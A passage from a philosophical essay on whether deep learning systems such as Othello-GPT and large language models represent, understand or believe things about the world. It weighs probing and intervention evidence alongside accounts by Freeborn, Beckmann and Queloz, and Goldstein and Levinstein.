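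*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a way to separate the network's contribution from the researchers'. In this account, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of the thing, the model tracks the property without memorizing it, "bridge principles" connect the model with the thing, and the system can use the model to derive the property. For Othello-GPT, the bridge principles would include the code for each square and the rule that turns outputs into moves. These principles belong to the system only if they are fixed in advance, run automatically and contribute to what the system can do, so a probe that researchers train afterwards is only evidence about the system.

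The probe seems best treated as a tool for finding the network's record of the board. The later layers were using that record before anyone trained a probe on it, and they would still use it if the researchers deleted the probe. The choice of probe limits what researchers can find, and they can check whether the network uses what they found by intervening on it.

However, Freeborn's conditions have an odd result when applied strictly. Othello-GPT outputs likely moves, so it can derive which moves are legal. It never outputs who owns square D5, so it may not understand who owns it, however well a probe can read this from its activations. If an engineer permanently attached the probe and displayed its answers, the enlarged system would meet the conditions, even though the network's activations would be unchanged.

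Freeborn has trouble with this boundary himself. In one of his examples, a network learns a formula for a doughnut-shaped surface from its values at individual points, and he credits the system with understanding that the surface has one hole. A separate algorithm has to extract the surface before anyone can work out the number of holes. In his main text he includes this step in the system, but in a footnote he calls the algorithm a tool of the human investigator. If it is only a tool, the system doesn't work out the number of holes itself.

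People's choices have a more lasting effect at the input. Othello's rules and opening position stay the same if we rotate the board 180 degrees or reflect it across either long diagonal. If a researcher read the code for C5 as F4 and rotated every other square the same way, the network's predictions would be just as legal and the probe just as accurate, but the record for D5 would describe E4. Four readings fit equally well, one for each possible opening move.

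Nothing inside the network determines which of the four readings is right, so we have to look at where the codes came from. In the championship data, the code for C5 occurs because a player put a disc on a particular square of a real board and someone wrote down its name. In the random games, a program chose the moves, but its programmers had named the squares, so the difference between C5 and F4 still goes back to a person's decision. This dependence is slight, because which squares are neighbours and which discs each move flips are the same on all four readings, and nobody taught the network either of those things.

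### Tracking the board and understanding it

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three grades of it. A network has *conceptual understanding* if one internal feature unites many appearances of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* if it links such features into facts, and *principled understanding* if it replaces a collection of memorized facts with a compact procedure that generates them. They count Othello-GPT as having state-of-the-world understanding, and of a dynamic kind, because its record of the board changes with each move.

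One objection is that a meteorologist could find the jet stream in a climate model's numbers even if the model had no variable for it, and we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams. The reply is that linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, that the board's layout appears in the probe directions, and that editing the network's internal record of the board changes its moves.

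These answers are better evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board than that it understands the board. In a climate model, the strength of a jet stream could be just the average eastward wind over a region. A linear probe could read that average too, and changing those winds would change the forecast. It is sensible to conclude that the climate model represents the jet stream without understanding it, and the three answers are consistent with saying the same about Othello-GPT.

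Another of Beckmann and Queloz's arguments concerns whether the network responds to the board as a whole. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had measured how far the probability of the network's top move fell when they changed its record of each square. In the network trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered much. In the championship network, distant squares mattered too. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to how an expert's move depends on the whole position. But the championship network was the one that broke down after a few unusual moves. Its sensitivity to distant squares might come from strategy or from confusion, and we can't tell which from these measurements.

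Their example of principled understanding is a network that learned addition modulo 113, in which one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. The sum of 55 and 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network first memorized its training examples. Much later in training, it began to treat each number as an angle, with 113 steps to a full circle, and to combine the angles using identities such as

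$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

A turn of 126 steps ends in the same place as a turn of 13, so the procedure also works for pairs of numbers that were not in the training examples.

Othello-GPT seems to have found nothing so compact, since it relies on many narrow rules for much of what it does. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard, it tracks the state of the game without having fully grasped the principle behind it. Freeborn's term "fractured understanding" describes such cases well. He thinks deep learning systems often learn real regularities but capture them in fragments that each work locally, instead of deriving them from a few reusable principles. A programmed chess engine is nearly the reverse, because it has one exact routine for each rule. Those who deny that it understands chess don't base their case on gaps in its rules.

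### From a board game to the open world

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that training a network to predict the next item can never produce an internal representation that the network uses. It doesn't follow that a given chatbot has such a representation, of chess or of anything else.

The discovery was possible because a program can supply the true contents of every square, and the rules of the game fix which moves are legal on an altered board. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to a fruit fly in biology, because its world has 64 squares with three states each and no hidden information. Some of what language models learn is almost as easy to check. Goldstein and Levinstein describe probes that read the locations of cities and the dates of events from Llama-2, and an atlas or a calendar can supply the right answers. There is no similar source for whether a remark was unkind,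 so people have to label the examples, and a probe that succeeds may have found what the labellers tend to think rather than unkindness itself.

The argument from training is also weaker for language models. Every game in the Othello data was legal, so an accurate board was always a good guide to the next move. People's writing contains mistakes, jokes and lies. If most writers put a bridge in the wrong city, a network that continues their text will do better by predicting the mistake. Training might produce one state that tracks where the bridge is and another that tracks what people say about it, but we can't tell from the goal of prediction which of these a researcher has found. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that training to predict text puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, though later stages add other rewards.

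Critics also object that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. They argue that when one islander describes a new catapult, the octopus can't know what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing shapes the network, so a long causal chain connects the two. They add that a barometer can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, and that many models now receive images as well as text. They reach no verdict on the octopus itself. Othello-GPT is an easier case because a list of moves completely determines the board, while messages about a catapult leave much about it undetermined.

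Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations because they meet conditions drawn from informational, causal, structural and selection-based theories, and reason in roughly the ways that people do. The weak point is that the evidence comes from different systems, and no single network in their survey passes every test. Much of the evidence about information and causes comes from Othello-GPT. The evidence about structure comes partly from GPT-3's answers about colours and compass directions, which show its behaviour and not its activations. They allow that systems can meet the conditions to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them to a lower degree.

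Evidence from inside a general model is more convincing. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This intervention resembles those on Othello-GPT and is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about the bridge. It doesn't establish that the model, like Othello-GPT, keeps an accurate record of a changing situation.

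Freeborn sets language models aside for a related reason. He thinks we should ask first whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world. The two questions need different evidence, since a model could have an excellent grasp of how people describe chess games and still lose track of where a bishop is on the board.

### Belief, understanding and consciousness

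Calling a representation a belief requires further premises. Goldstein and Levinstein think nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act. On one view they discuss, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On that view, to say that Othello-GPT believes D5 is black, we would also have to say it wants something, and the only candidate is to predict the next move. Cummins's 1986 conditions would also require the network to use its record as a premise and assess it against evidence. The network that estimated which of two Othello games it was seeing comes closer to meeting these conditions than Othello-GPT does.

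There is a stronger case that chatbots and the agents companies build on them have goals, since they can carry out long programming tasks. But Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious threat to the view that these systems have beliefs, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. One could reply that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, or that one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variation. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive.

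Anyone who claims that a network understands must assume that grasping connections consists in having the right internal organization. Beckmann and Queloz argue for something like this, and Searle denies it. Freeborn mostly avoids the dispute by proposing a deliberately thin notion of understanding that requires no awareness. Searle could accept that a network understands in that sense and still say that it understands nothing.

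Attributing consciousness to a network requires much stronger premises than attributing representations to it. Representations need not be conscious, as Yetman points out, so finding one is not by itself evidence of experience. We would also need a theory on which some kind of representation is enough for experience, and evidence that the network has that kind. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the philosopher David Rosenthal's idea that colour experiences involve a space of similarities, in which red is closer to orange than to yellow. Models trained only on text arrange colour words in a partly similar way. But so does a paint manufacturer's colour chart, so a theory of this sort needs some further condition for experience.
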